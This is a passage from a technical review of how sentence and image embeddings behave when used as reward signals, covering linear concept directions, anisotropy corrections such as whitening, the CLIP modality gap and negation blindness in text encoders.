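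These counterexamples refute the strong claim that networks store every feature as a direction. The weaker claim that they store some features this way is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always exclude a feature that fails the test. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for each claim. By that standard, we can learn little from most of this evidence about sentence vectors used in rewards. The mathematical arguments cover only the last layer of models that predict the next word, and experiments usually find the clearest directions in middle layers, whereas sentence encoders normally build their output from the last layer. Linear structure also seems to depend on frequency. It appeared for relations whose members often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as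 company and chief executive. If this pattern holds more widely, a reason about an unusual manipulation task is less likely to be stored as a direction than one about size or colour.

Some concepts, such as being an animal, have no opposite to subtract. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the framework to these cases by giving the category its own vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) instead treats a concept as a region. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and a bird is whatever passes the thresholds for flying, having feathers and laying eggs. A single direction can only add attributes together. If "lifts puck cleanly" requires a score of at least 1 for lifting and 1 for cleanness, a clumsy lift scoring 3 and 0 fails the requirement but still has a higher total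 than an acceptable lift scoring 1 and 1.

### Angles that training does not fix

Using cosine similarity assumes that the angle between two vectors is meaningful. Park and colleagues show that a language model's training may not determine that angle. The model computes the probability of the next word from the dot product of a context vector and a word vector. If we triple one entry of every word vector and divide the matching entry of every context vector by three, the dot products and the model's predictions stay the same, but the angles among the word vectors change. For example, tripling the second entry of the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) lowers their cosine from 0.71 to 0.32.

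Their solution is to choose a measure of angle that suits the concepts. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. A causal inner product is a replacement for the ordinary dot product that makes the directions of all such concepts perpendicular. They estimate one from the model's vocabulary:

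⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Its inverse gives less weight to the directions in which they vary most. Park and colleagues prove that, under a causal inner product, the direction used to read a concept and the direction used to steer it become the same vector. In experiments on Llama 2, an open language model, they found that separable concepts such as gender and language were close to perpendicular.

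Critics reply that almost any directions would be nearly perpendicular, since even random vectors are in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lee and colleagues cite further work showing that the covariance correction can itself make random vectors nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an essay by some of these critics, reports the same geometry practically everywhere, including where the theory does not predict it. The objection undermines perpendicularity as evidence for the theory, but it does not affect the argument about undetermined angles. In reward design, too, a cosine near zero between the directions for "larger" and "redder" is reassuring only if both directions have first been shown to predict their concepts, because a random direction would give the same result.

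The undetermined angles matter for ReCouPLe because it uses c, the cosine between the reason and task vectors. T5's encoder passes its vectors to a decoder, the half of the network that generates text, and the decoder multiplies them by weight matrices. Tripling one entry of every encoder vector and dividing the matching decoder weights by three would leave T5's output unchanged but alter the cosines between sentence vectors. ReCouPLe's trajectory encoder could compensate for this change in the total reward, but it could not restore the original value of c.

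Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a quantity of this kind belongs to one set of weights and not to the function the model computes. They accept that the weights in use have a definite geometry, which may be stable, but researchers would have to show that stability by repeating the training. The argument applies less to CLIP, because its training uses the cosine between captions and pictures, so stretching one entry of its embeddings would change its behaviour.

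### Storing a concept and reading it out

Even a perfectly consistent concept direction can be the wrong vector to score with. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two vectors for each feature: the representation vector, which is added to an embedding when the feature is present, and the probe vector, whose dot product with the embedding recovers the feature's value. A probe vector for size has to be perpendicular to the representation vector for redness, but it does not have to point in the same direction as the representation vector for size.

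Suppose that size adds (1, 0) to an embedding and redness adds (0.8, 0.6).

| Cube | Embedding | Score with size's representation vector (1, 0) | Score with size's probe vector (1, −1.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large blue | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Small red | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Large red | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.8 | 1 |

Rewarding along the representation vector rewards redness almost as much as size, while rewarding along the probe vector doesn't reward redness at all. The cosine between the two vectors is only 0.6.

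Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's representation vector and its probe vector can be almost perpendicular while the probe still works. They start with nearly perpendicular vectors, one per feature, and use each as both the feature's representation and its probe. They then add the same long vector to every representation vector, and a different long vector to every probe vector. The two added vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the original vectors, so the dot products between probes and representations hardly change. But if each added vector is three times as long as the originals, the cosine between a feature's representation vector and its probe vector falls to 1/(1 + 3²) = 0.1, and the cosine between the representation vectors of two different features rises to 0.9.

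This cannot happen if both vectors are short. When neither vector is longer than γ and the probes are accurate to within ε, the cosine between the vectors is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With ε = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.9 for γ = 1 and 0.225 for γ = 2. The bound does not automatically apply to CLIP, because CLIP scales each whole embedding to length 1, which does not limit the lengths of the feature vectors inside it.

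A T5 sentence vector contains whatever the sentence's features added to it, so it is closer to a representation vector than to a probe. T5 wasn't trained to use this vector to probe other vectors, though ReCouPLe's trained trajectory encoder can partly compensate. A frozen CLIP has no such trained encoder to compensate, but its own training prepares text vectors to score pictures. However, that training only requires a whole caption to score higher than other captions for a picture, which a text vector can do without isolating one property.

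Linear probes also need more dimensions than non-linear methods. If at most k of m possible features are present at once, an encoder can make all of them readable by linear probes with a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m, and Garg and colleagues prove that it cannot use far fewer. A non-linear method needs only about k log(m/k). Doubling the number of features present therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions that linear probes require. A dot-product reward is a linear probe, so cluttered scenes should be harder for it than simple ones.

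### Adding concepts in CLIP

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, tested a more demanding form of the shared-direction claim, in which the vectors of concepts add up:

u(green, house) ≈ u₀ + u(green) + u(house)

Here u₀ is the average vector over all combinations of colours and objects in a set. The vector u(green) is the average over the green combinations minus u₀. If the formula held exactly, changing green to red would move the vector by the same amount for every object. Trager and colleagues call such averages "ideal words", which differ from the vectors of the actual words. For example, the word "house" affects what "green" means in "a photo of a green house". When the researchers gave an image generator the sum of the ideal words instead, it produced green-coloured houses.

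They then used ideal words to label photographs in MIT-States, a collection of objects in different conditions. Ideal words gave the right attribute for 21.4% of images, compared with 19.3% for prompts that named the attribute alone and 16.2% for prompts that named every possible attribute-object pair. On a collection of shoe photographs, the figures were 19.2%, 10.3% and 17.1%. Averaging an adjective over many nouns therefore gives a better direction than encoding it once, but about one in five is low accuracy for a reward signal.

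Averaging can also weaken a spurious feature. In the Waterbirds data set, the background (land or water) can mislead a classifier that distinguishes land birds from water birds. Trager and colleagues averaged the text vectors for each kind of bird over both backgrounds, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 45.3% to 64.6%. On photographs of faces, averaging over gender raised the worst group's accuracy in recognising hair colour from 72.8% to 83.9%, while average accuracy fell by two points. A reward designer who already suspects that colour is a spurious feature could likewise average the vectors for "the larger red cube" and "the larger blue cube".

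They also explain what the difference between two CLIP text vectors measures. They model the probability that caption x belongs to picture y as proportional to exp(u(x)·v(y)), where u and v are the text and image vectors. The dot product of v(y) with u(x₁) − u(x₂) is then the log-odds of the first caption against the second, so the difference validly measures which caption CLIP matches to the picture. For "large" and "small" captions, it measures size only if CLIP tells them apart by size rather than by something that accompanies it. Exact additivity would also require colour and object to be independent given the picture. They are not independent for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, so this requirement matters for attribute binding.

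Some of the additive structure in text may come from repeated words, since every "green" prompt contains "green". But Trager and colleagues saw a similar pattern among "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which share no words. Berasi and colleagues (2025) looked for additive structure in CLIP's image vectors. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) describes their method, which splits image vectors into object and attribute directions and recombines these to recognise unseen pairs, such as a blue square. Unit-length vectors lie on a sphere, so the method first projects them onto a flat space that touches the sphere. It also gives more weight to images that match the text for their attribute and object.

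### Rotations instead of straight lines

On a sphere, a change in meaning might be better described as a rotation than as the addition of a fixed vector. Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, tested this on pairs of sentences in which the second is a negative, conditional or more polite version of the first. For each pair, they rotated the space so that the original sentence pointed in a standard direction, then recorded the change between the two sentences. They averaged these changes over many pairs and rotated the average back to predict the embedding of the changed version of a new sentence. They scored each prediction by its cosine with the real embedding.

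Across three encoders and seven languages, the rotation method scored an average of 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionals and 0.762 for politeness. A simpler method that averages the difference vectors did almost as well. It scored 0.83 on SICK, a collection of English sentence pairs, compared with 0.84 for the rotation method, and both scored 0.97 on a test of grammatical changes. A single rotation of the whole space, the same for every sentence, scored only 0.67 on SICK. The experiments show that some sentence changes are fairly consistent, but give little reason to prefer rotations to difference vectors.

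The scores are also hard to interpret because a sentence and its negation often have similar vectors. A method that left the original vector unchanged could score well, but it was not one of the two baselines. The direction of negation therefore needs a more specific test.

### The same concept in different contexts

A direction found among cubes is useful for a general reward only if it also works for other objects. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested this kind of transfer in 46 vision encoders, including CLIP-like models trained on captions, models trained on images alone, and classifiers trained on labels. The ten concepts were number, age, object identity and seven attributes from MIT-States. The researchers sorted the images for each concept into contexts. For example, the change from two to three appeared in handwritten digits, raised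 fingers, rendered spheres and dots.

Real photographs seldom differ in only one concept, so the researchers built approximate pairs. Within each context, they matched every image of "two" with an image of "three", minimizing the total distance between the matched vectors, then subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. Direction consistency is the average cosine between these differences and a common direction. Within a context, the common direction for each pair is the average of all the other pairs' differences. Across contexts, it is the average of the differences in one context, which the researchers compare with the individual differences in another. They repeated the calculation with random pairs of images and counted a result as significant only if it exceeded this baseline after a correction for the number of tests.

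Within contexts, 99.1% of 2,530 tests were significant, and no concept fell below 97.8%. Across contexts, only 52.2% of 13,984 tests were significant. The table gives the cross-context results for each concept. Its last column gives the rank correlation, over the 46 models, between consistency within contexts and consistency across them.

| Change | Significant across contexts | Rank correlation |
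|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% | 0.89 |
| Young to old | 94.6% | 0.53 |
| Foggy to sunny | 85.5% | 0.77 |
| Ancient to modern | 81.7% | 0.57 |
| Bright to dark | 77.2% | 0.79 |
| Ripe to unripe | 68.5% | 0.38 |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% | 0.59 |
| Two to three | 46.9% | 0.68 |
| Cooked to raw | 44.7% | 0.51 |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% | 0.52 |

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that a direction transfers when the visual cue stays the same. A horse has much the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, and wrinkles indicate age on both faces and hands. Three fingers and the digit 3 share no such cue. Sample size probably also explains part of the spread. The dog and horse tests had about 151 images of each animal per context, while the MIT-States attributes had 30 images per class and up to ten contexts, which made the significance threshold stricter.

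CLIP-like models did better than the rest. In a classifier trained on labels, 8 of the 12 cross-context results for the change from two to three were no better than the baseline, as were 11 of the 12 for the change from clean to dirty. In CLIP, all 12 results for number were significant, as were 11 of the 12 for cleanliness. Models with more consistent directions were also more accurate when the researchers used a direction from one context to classify images in another.

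A significant result can still be a weak one, however. These are CLIP's cosines for the change from two to three:

| Direction taken from | Tested on dots | Tested on fingers | Tested on digits | Tested on spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Fingers | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Digits | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Spheres | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

The cross-context figures somewhat understate the agreement, because matched images also differ in ways unrelated to number. Dividing each figure by the within-context figure in the same column roughly removes this noise and estimates the cosine between the two average directions. For dots and spheres, this gives 0.29/0.72 = 0.40 one way and 0.21/0.51 = 0.41 the other. The two estimates are about as close for every other pair. By this estimate, the angle between CLIP's directions for "one more" ranges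 from 66 degrees (dots and spheres) to 81 degrees (dots and fingers). For SigLIP, a newer encoder of the same type, the range is roughly 45 to 75 degrees.

Because of these angles, the single direction that best fits all four contexts would have an average cosine of only about 0.68 with the contexts' separate directions in CLIP, and 0.75 in SigLIP. No wording of "three instead of two" can produce a text direction with a higher average. Naming the context, as in "three fingers", could avoid this limit, but the designer would then need a different sentence for each context. The ten concepts did not include size, so how well "larger" carries over from cubes to other objects remains open.

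### From text directions to image directions

Sonthalia and colleagues took their directions from images, whereas a reward designer takes one from text. The most useful measurement would be the angle between the image and text directions for the same concept, for example between "dirty" minus "clean" in the text encoder and the average change from clean to dirty photographs in the image encoder. Published measurements of this angle appear to be rare.

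Several methods assume that a concept has the same direction in text vectors as in image vectors. *Hide and Seek* (2026), for instance, models a CLIP vector as the centre of all text or all image vectors plus an offset for the concept, and takes the offset to be the same for both. An experiment by Trager and colleagues gives this assumption indirect support. To find pictures of a particular shirt, they started from the text vector for "a person wearing a shirt" in some setting, subtracted the average image vector of shirts in general, and added the average image vector of five pictures of that shirt. On a scale where 100 means that the right picture always came first, this scored 37.0, against 17.6 for text alone and 22.1 without the subtraction. Adding a difference between image vectors to a text vector therefore improved the search. But finding one shirt among 100 fashion items is a different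 task from ranking pictures by a property such as size.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It learned new concept directions for 100 image classes and compared them with the original CLIP concept vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.65 (range 0.56 to 0.82), which the paper interprets as evidence that the directions kept their meaning. But the original vectors of different concepts had an average similarity of 0.69. On average, a learned direction was therefore no closer to its own concept's original vector than the original vectors of two different concepts were to each other, so the 0.65 average cannot show that the directions kept their meaning.

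There is also evidence that text vectors sometimes contain information that their dot products with images don't reflect well. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that CLIP's text vectors already contained enough information to tell a correct caption from one with its words rearranged, but that multiplying them by a learned matrix helped the model match images to the correct caption.

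## How much of a sentence vector is common to all sentences?

Sentences about unrelated things often have similar vectors. In some encoders, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen sentences is above 0.9. Researchers call this anisotropy, which means that the vectors occupy a narrow part of the space instead of spreading out in all directions. When a reward model uses a sentence vector as a direction, it also uses the part that all sentence vectors share, which has nothing to do with what the author meant.

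### A shared mean, a dominant dimension and unequal variance

Anisotropy has several components. The average of all sentence vectors may be long, in which case each vector is this shared mean plus a smaller part specific to the sentence. The vectors may also have unequal variance, differing from their mean far more in some directions than in others. Finally, a single entry of the vector, called a dominant dimension, may outweigh the hundreds of others. It adds to the shared mean if it is large in every sentence, and to the unequal variance if it varies a lot between sentences.

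The most common measure is the average cosine between random pairs of sentence vectors, which mainly reflects their shared mean. If all vectors have length 1, the average cosine of independently drawn pairs is exactly the squared length of the mean vector, so an average of 0.81 implies a mean vector of length 0.9. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) argue that average cosine does not measure isotropy, which in statistics means equal variance in all directions. A round cloud of points centred on (10, 0) has equal variance in both directions, yet its average cosine is close to 1. A cloud centred on the origin and stretched along one line has an average cosine of about 0, although nearly all its variance lies along that line.

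They prefer IsoScore, which uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_d along the principal components. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. The definition simplifies to

IsoScore = (n − 1) / (d − 1), where n = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

Here n is the effective number of directions. IsoScore is 1 when all d variances are equal (n = d) and 0 when one direction holds all the variance (n = 1). Subtracting the mean does not change it. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore reports both average cosine, as a sign of how distinct individual vectors are, and IsoScore, as a sign of how much of the space they use.

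The dispute is partly about what "isotropy" means. A designer who uses a single unmodified sentence vector needs to know the average cosine, whatever it is called, because the vector includes the shared mean. Subtracting one sentence vector from another removes that mean, so a designer who uses difference vectors should worry more about unequal variance and dominant dimensions.

### From BERT to current encoders

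The early findings concerned language models not trained to produce sentence vectors. Ethayarajh found in 2019 that average cosines approached 1 in the upper layers of models such as BERT and GPT-2, as Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) recount in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*. Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few "rogue dimensions" dominated these cosines. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) give an extreme case in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*. In XLM-R, a multilingual model, random sentences had an average cosine of 0.99, and a single dimension contributed 0.89 of it. In a sentence encoder derived from XLM-R, the average was only 0.27.

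Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured 19 encoders, including these seven:

| Encoder | Type | Average cosine | IsoScore | Variance in largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Language model | 0.996 | 0.002 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | Language model | 0.954 | 0.029 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Language model | 0.572 | 0.002 | 15.0% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | Sentence encoder | 0.406 | 0.008 | 2.6% |
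| E5-large | Sentence encoder | 0.696 | 0.118 | 0.2% |
| BGE-large | Sentence encoder | 0.308 | 0.124 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | Sentence encoder | 0.016 | 0.222 | 0.3% |

The measures can differ on which encoder is more crowded. E5-large has a higher average cosine than Qwen2.5-7B, but its variance is spread over roughly 120 effective directions and it has no dominant dimension. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) found the same combination in four Turkish language models, where random sentences had average cosines between 0.78 and 0.98 but the strongest component held only 6–9% of the variance.

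Some recent encoders take an instruction along with the text, and the instruction also changes the geometry of the embeddings. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) encoded 10,000 Wikipedia texts with one such model, gte-Qwen2. The embeddings had an IsoScore of 0.005 with instructions for classification and 0.078 with instructions for judging similarity.

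The choice of texts also matters. *Beyond coauthorship* (Choi, 2026) encoded 120,323 papers on transport research and found a median cosine of 0.833 between arbitrary papers. The median fell to −0.010 after Choi subtracted the mean, removed the strongest remaining direction and rescaled every dimension. Subtracting the mean probably caused most of this drop, because that step alone brings the average dot product between random pairs to zero. Choi instead credits the second step, arguing that the strongest direction encodes the mean of the collection, but the first step had already removed the mean. The original vectors were presumably similar partly because all the papers were about transport. Reasons about cubes and grippers would likewise have more in common than sentences drawn at random, so published averages may understate the problem for a reward designer.

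For T5, the encoder in ReCouPLe, the evidence is indirect, because a published average cosine for its sentence vectors is hard to find. *Sentence-T5* (Ni, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues, 2021) averaged the token vectors of the original T5 encoder. Linear classifiers trained on these averages reached a mean accuracy of 89.0% on seven tasks, compared with 84.9% for BERT. But the cosine similarities had a rank correlation of only 0.56 with human ratings of sentence similarity, and 0.10 when the first token's vector was used instead of the average. Training on sentence pairs raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.82 and left classification accuracy almost unchanged, at 88.7%. The original vectors therefore contained information that their cosines did not reflect well, which Ni and colleagues attribute to anisotropy.

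Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, studied a group of language models that included T5. In most of these models, layers with a longer mean vector also had a higher average cosine, which suggests that the mean vector is the component that matters most in T5. They also found crowding in speech and image models, so the statistics of language cannot be the only cause.

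### What a cosine, a difference and a projection keep

Suppose the first entry of a vector is the same for all sentences, the second represents size, and the third represents the state of the gripper. "The cube is larger" has the vector A = (3, 1, 0), and "the gripper is closed" has the vector B = (3, 0, 1). The two sentences share no specific content.

| Calculation | Result | Result after subtracting the mean (3, 0, 0) |
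|---|---|---|
| Cosine of A and B | 0.9 | 0 |
| Difference A − B | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| Projection of B onto A | (2.7, 0.9, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Remainder of B | (0.3, −0.9, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The cosine mostly reflects the shared entry. The difference removes that entry and keeps both specific parts. The projection is misleading because it gives B a value of 0.9 for size, although "the gripper is closed" does not mention size. The remainder then contains −0.9 to compensate.

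ReCouPLe projects trajectories onto a sentence vector in the same way. If A is the reason, moving a trajectory one unit along the shared entry raises its dot product with A by 3, while moving it one unit along size raises the dot product by only 1. The dot product rises fastest in the direction of A, and 90% of A's squared length lies in the shared entry, so training pushes the preferred trajectory mainly along the part that all reasons share. An encoder could lower the reason loss by using that part to record which trajectories people prefer in general, without learning what distinguishes one reason from another. The shared part also inflates the cosine between the reason and the task description.

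A simple correction makes the cosines easier to interpret. If all vectors have equally long specific parts, perpendicular to the shared part, and the average cosine is ρ, then

cosine of the specific parts = (measured cosine − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

*Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) used this formula to compare more than 60 sentence encoders, estimating ρ from 250,000 random pairs. In the toy space, "the cube is smaller" could be (3, −1, 0). Its cosine with A is 0.8, which looks like close agreement, but with ρ = 0.9 the corrected value is −1. Within one encoder, the correction cannot change which of two pairs is more similar, because it shifts and scales every cosine in the same way.

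Subtraction removes the shared mean but not a dominant dimension whose value differs between the two sentences. If a fourth entry depends on sentence length and is 5 for A and 1 for B, the difference becomes (0, 1, −1, 4), and its cosine with the size direction falls from 0.71 to 0.24. Using pairs with nearly identical wording, such as "the cube is larger" and "the cube is smaller", reduces this risk.

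### Corrections and their side effects

Mean subtraction, the mildest correction, replaces each vector x with x − μ, where μ is the average over some reference collection. Subtracting μ leaves the difference between any two vectors unchanged, so it only helps designers who use individual sentence vectors. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, tested a similar method that removes each vector's component along the mean direction. Classification improved significantly in 29 of 38 models and did not get significantly worse in any.

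A stronger correction subtracts the mean and then deletes the directions with the most variance. Parupudi deleted ten such directions from each encoder and compared cosines with reference labels for sentence pairs. In the nine encoders whose largest dimension held more than 1% of the variance, the average rank correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417. In the other ten encoders, it fell by 0.014, apparently because their leading directions carried meaning. Deleting ten random directions had little effect, so the improvement in the first nine did not come merely from having fewer dimensions.

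This correction could remove the concept the reward depends on if the reference collection consists of the designer's own sentences. For example, if half of them are "the cube is larger" and the other half are "the cube is smaller", the direction with the most variance may well correspond to size, and the correction would delete it.

Whitening goes further and rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction:

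z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

After whitening, the dot product of two differences a and b is aᵀΣ⁻¹b, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. The causal inner product of Park and colleagues has the same form but uses the covariance of word vectors.

Ono and colleagues estimated Σ from up to 100,000 texts or words per model. In GPT-2, whitening raised the rank correlation with human ratings of word similarity from 0.263 to 0.620 on one benchmark. On sentence similarity, however, whitening lowered the correlation from 0.633 to 0.578 for BERT and from 0.840 to 0.786 for a BERT model tuned for that task. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024) reports that whitening lowered average classification accuracy in all eight models tested. BERT lost about 3 points and LLaMA, a larger language model, lost about 15.

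Whitening magnifies directions in which the vectors hardly vary, and these may contain mostly noise. This could explain the loss, even though a linear classifier could in principle undo whitening when Σ has full rank. The problem is much worse with a small collection. If there are no more sentences than dimensions, whitening fitted to those sentences makes every pair of them equally dissimilar, whatever they mean. One of Forooghi and colleagues' data sets had 3,777 sentences, fewer than LLaMA's 4,096 dimensions, and accuracy on it fell from 90.4% to 60.8%. A reward designer with a few dozen reasons would therefore have to estimate Σ from a large outside collection.

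Unequal variance can also reverse the sign of a comparison. In one test, Ono and colleagues measured whether musical instruments are closer than weapons to pleasant words, relative to unpleasant ones. The effect was −0.87 with GPT-2's original vectors, which would mean that weapons were more pleasant, and +1.05 after whitening. A shared mean largely cancels out in this test because it compares differences between cosines, so the reversal suggests that dominant directions can distort a difference vector too. It does not show which version is right for any particular concept. Across seven models and ten tests, whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant in 22 of 70 cases.

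### When small differences are enough

Anisotropy need not destroy information. Adding the same vector to every embedding may hardly change the ranking of a sentence's nearest neighbours, and subtracting that vector recovers the original embeddings exactly. Choi predicted which researchers would later write papers together by using embeddings to find the 20 researchers most similar to each. The original vectors, which had a median cosine of 0.833, did one to two percentage points better than a version that combined corrected vectors with other data.

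Rudman and Eickhoff argue that anisotropy is often useful. They trained three language models on nine tasks while raising or lowering IsoScore, and lowering it improved performance in most cases. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that gte-Qwen2, whose IsoScore for classification was only 0.005, could classify well with very few of its dimensions. The first two of its 3,584 dimensions gave a classification score of 76.3, compared with 75.7 for all 1,024 dimensions of E5-large.

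In these two studies, however, a trained component learned which differences mattered, so they support designs with a trained trajectory encoder more than designs with two frozen encoders. Suppose two sentence vectors have equal length and cosine ρ. To raise a trajectory's score on one sentence without changing its score on the other, the trained encoder must move the trajectory's vector at least 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as far as it would if the sentence vectors were perpendicular. This factor is 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. A network can learn to make such movements, but if training stops early or penalizes large weights, it may end up treating the two sentences alike.

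### The gap between images and text

CLIP-like encoders have a further offset, called the modality gap, between their image vectors and text vectors. The two sets of vectors form separate clusters, even though training pulls each image towards its caption. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews competing explanations. One is that the untrained encoders already place images and text in separate narrow cones, which training fails to merge. But in other experiments, neither the encoders' starting point nor differences between the two kinds of data explained the gap.

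The modality gap causes obvious errors when a system ranks images and texts together. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) used CLIP to search text documents and gradually replaced them with screenshots. The search score fell from 0.22 with text alone to 0.02 with 99% screenshots, because CLIP ranked the few remaining texts first whether or not they were relevant. CLIP scored higher with only screenshots than with only text.

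A reward based on CLIP resembles the last case because it compares one sentence only with images. Let t be the sentence vector and v₁ and v₂ the vectors of two images. Preferences between the images depend only on the difference in score, t·(v₁ − v₂), so an offset common to all images cancels. The offset does not cancel if the reward adds up over time and attempts differ in length. If it contributes 0.2 at each step, an attempt that lasts 50 steps longer gains 10 points from its length alone.

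The offset on the text side does not cancel either. Write t as h + t′, where h is the average text vector and t′ is specific to the sentence:

t·(v₁ − v₂) = h·(v₁ − v₂) + t′·(v₁ − v₂)

The first term is the same for every sentence, so it rewards images for lying closer to the direction of the average caption, whatever the designer asked for. If h is three times as long as t′, a difference between two images along h counts three times as much as an equal difference along t′. Subtracting the vector of a second sentence removes h, which is one reason to use a baseline sentence, as some CLIP rewards do.

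Closing the gap between image and text vectors is an unreliable remedy. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) moved the average image and text vectors steadily closer together on ten image-classification data sets, and accuracy eventually fell. Adding the same vector to every image vector can change which class wins, because classification compares several sentences for one image and the shift changes each sentence's score by an amount that depends on its text vector. A reward compares several images for one sentence, so with a dot product the same shift leaves their ranking unchanged. The size of the gap is also a poor guide to choosing an encoder. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) found that CLIP-type models with very different gaps could be about equally good at matching images and captions.

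## Does the vector register "not", "and" and "or"?

People often explain a preference by what did not happen, as in "the arm does not touch the wall". The word "not" reverses the meaning but leaves every other word in place. If an encoder produces nearly the same vector with or without "not", a reward built on that vector may give the robot a high score for hitting the wall. Negation blindness is this failure of similarity scores to change as they should when a sentence is negated. "And" and "or" pose a related problem because they determine how a score should combine two concepts, while a dot product can only add the concepts' contributions.

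### A sentence and its negation in text encoders

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested ten text encoders on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the original was closer to its negation or to the second sentence. One pair was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". BGE-base, a widely used encoder, gave this pair a cosine similarity of 0.88, but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.96. Among pairs rated near-equivalent, eight recent encoders placed the second sentence closer than the negation 77% of the time. Among pairs rated only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time.

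A high score for a negated pair is not always a defect. The two sentences share a topic, which is what matters for search, and human ratings also mostly reflect topic. But as instructions to a robot, the sentences require opposite behaviour. Anisotropy does not explain the high scores. BGE-large gave the polar bear sentence and its negation 0.94, and correcting for the average cosine of 0.308 that Parupudi measured in BGE-large lowers this only to 0.91.

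A trained trajectory encoder can compensate for similar sentence vectors by moving trajectories further. At a cosine of 0.96, it has to move them seven times as far to create the same gap between the two scores as it would if the vectors were exactly opposite. Cao did not test a T5 encoder, so the figure for ReCouPLe could be better or worse.

A harder test, SemAntoNeg, combines negation with antonyms, so "not large" should match "small". Encoders must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates. The eight recent encoders averaged 59%, while the older all-mpnet-base scored 31%, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. An encoder built on a language model with 7 billion parameters scored 82%, but one from the same family with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 55%.

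The vectors contain more information about negation than their cosines reflect. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so Cao calculated how much each dimension helped rank paraphrases above negations, then gave the helpful ones exponentially more weight. Weights fitted to 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised the eight encoders' average from 59% to 74%. Weights fitted to simple negations raised it by only about two points, so a designer would need to fit them to examples that resemble the actual reasons.

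Fine-tuning changes the encoder itself, moving a sentence's vector towards that of its paraphrase and away from that of its negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) tunes all-mpnet-base this way and compares it with other tuned encoders, including a T5-based one trained on 50,000 negation-focused triples. That T5-based encoder would be a natural candidate to replace the plain T5 in ReCouPLe. But a tuning method does not always work on every model. Cao recounts that BERTNOT worked on the smaller version of BERT but not on the larger one.

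### Negation or word overlap?

In comparisons like Cao's, negating a sentence changes a word or two, while a paraphrase may replace most of the words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. This overlap was about 0.72 between an instruction and its natural reversal, and 0.06 between an instruction and a full restatement. With texts like these, the reversal moved the vector less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons.

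Frias then built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases had equal overlap. The reversal now moved the vector more than the paraphrase in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best of nine encoder set-ups distinguished reversals from paraphrases with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. (AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Each condition had only ten pairs, but the results contradict the idea that text encoders cannot represent negation at all.

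This helps a reward designer only a little, because people who write reasons do not match them for word overlap. Frias also audited a deployed check that used an encoder to decide whether a rewritten instruction had kept its meaning. "Withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" scored 0.96, and the check missed all 56 changes that broke the meaning.

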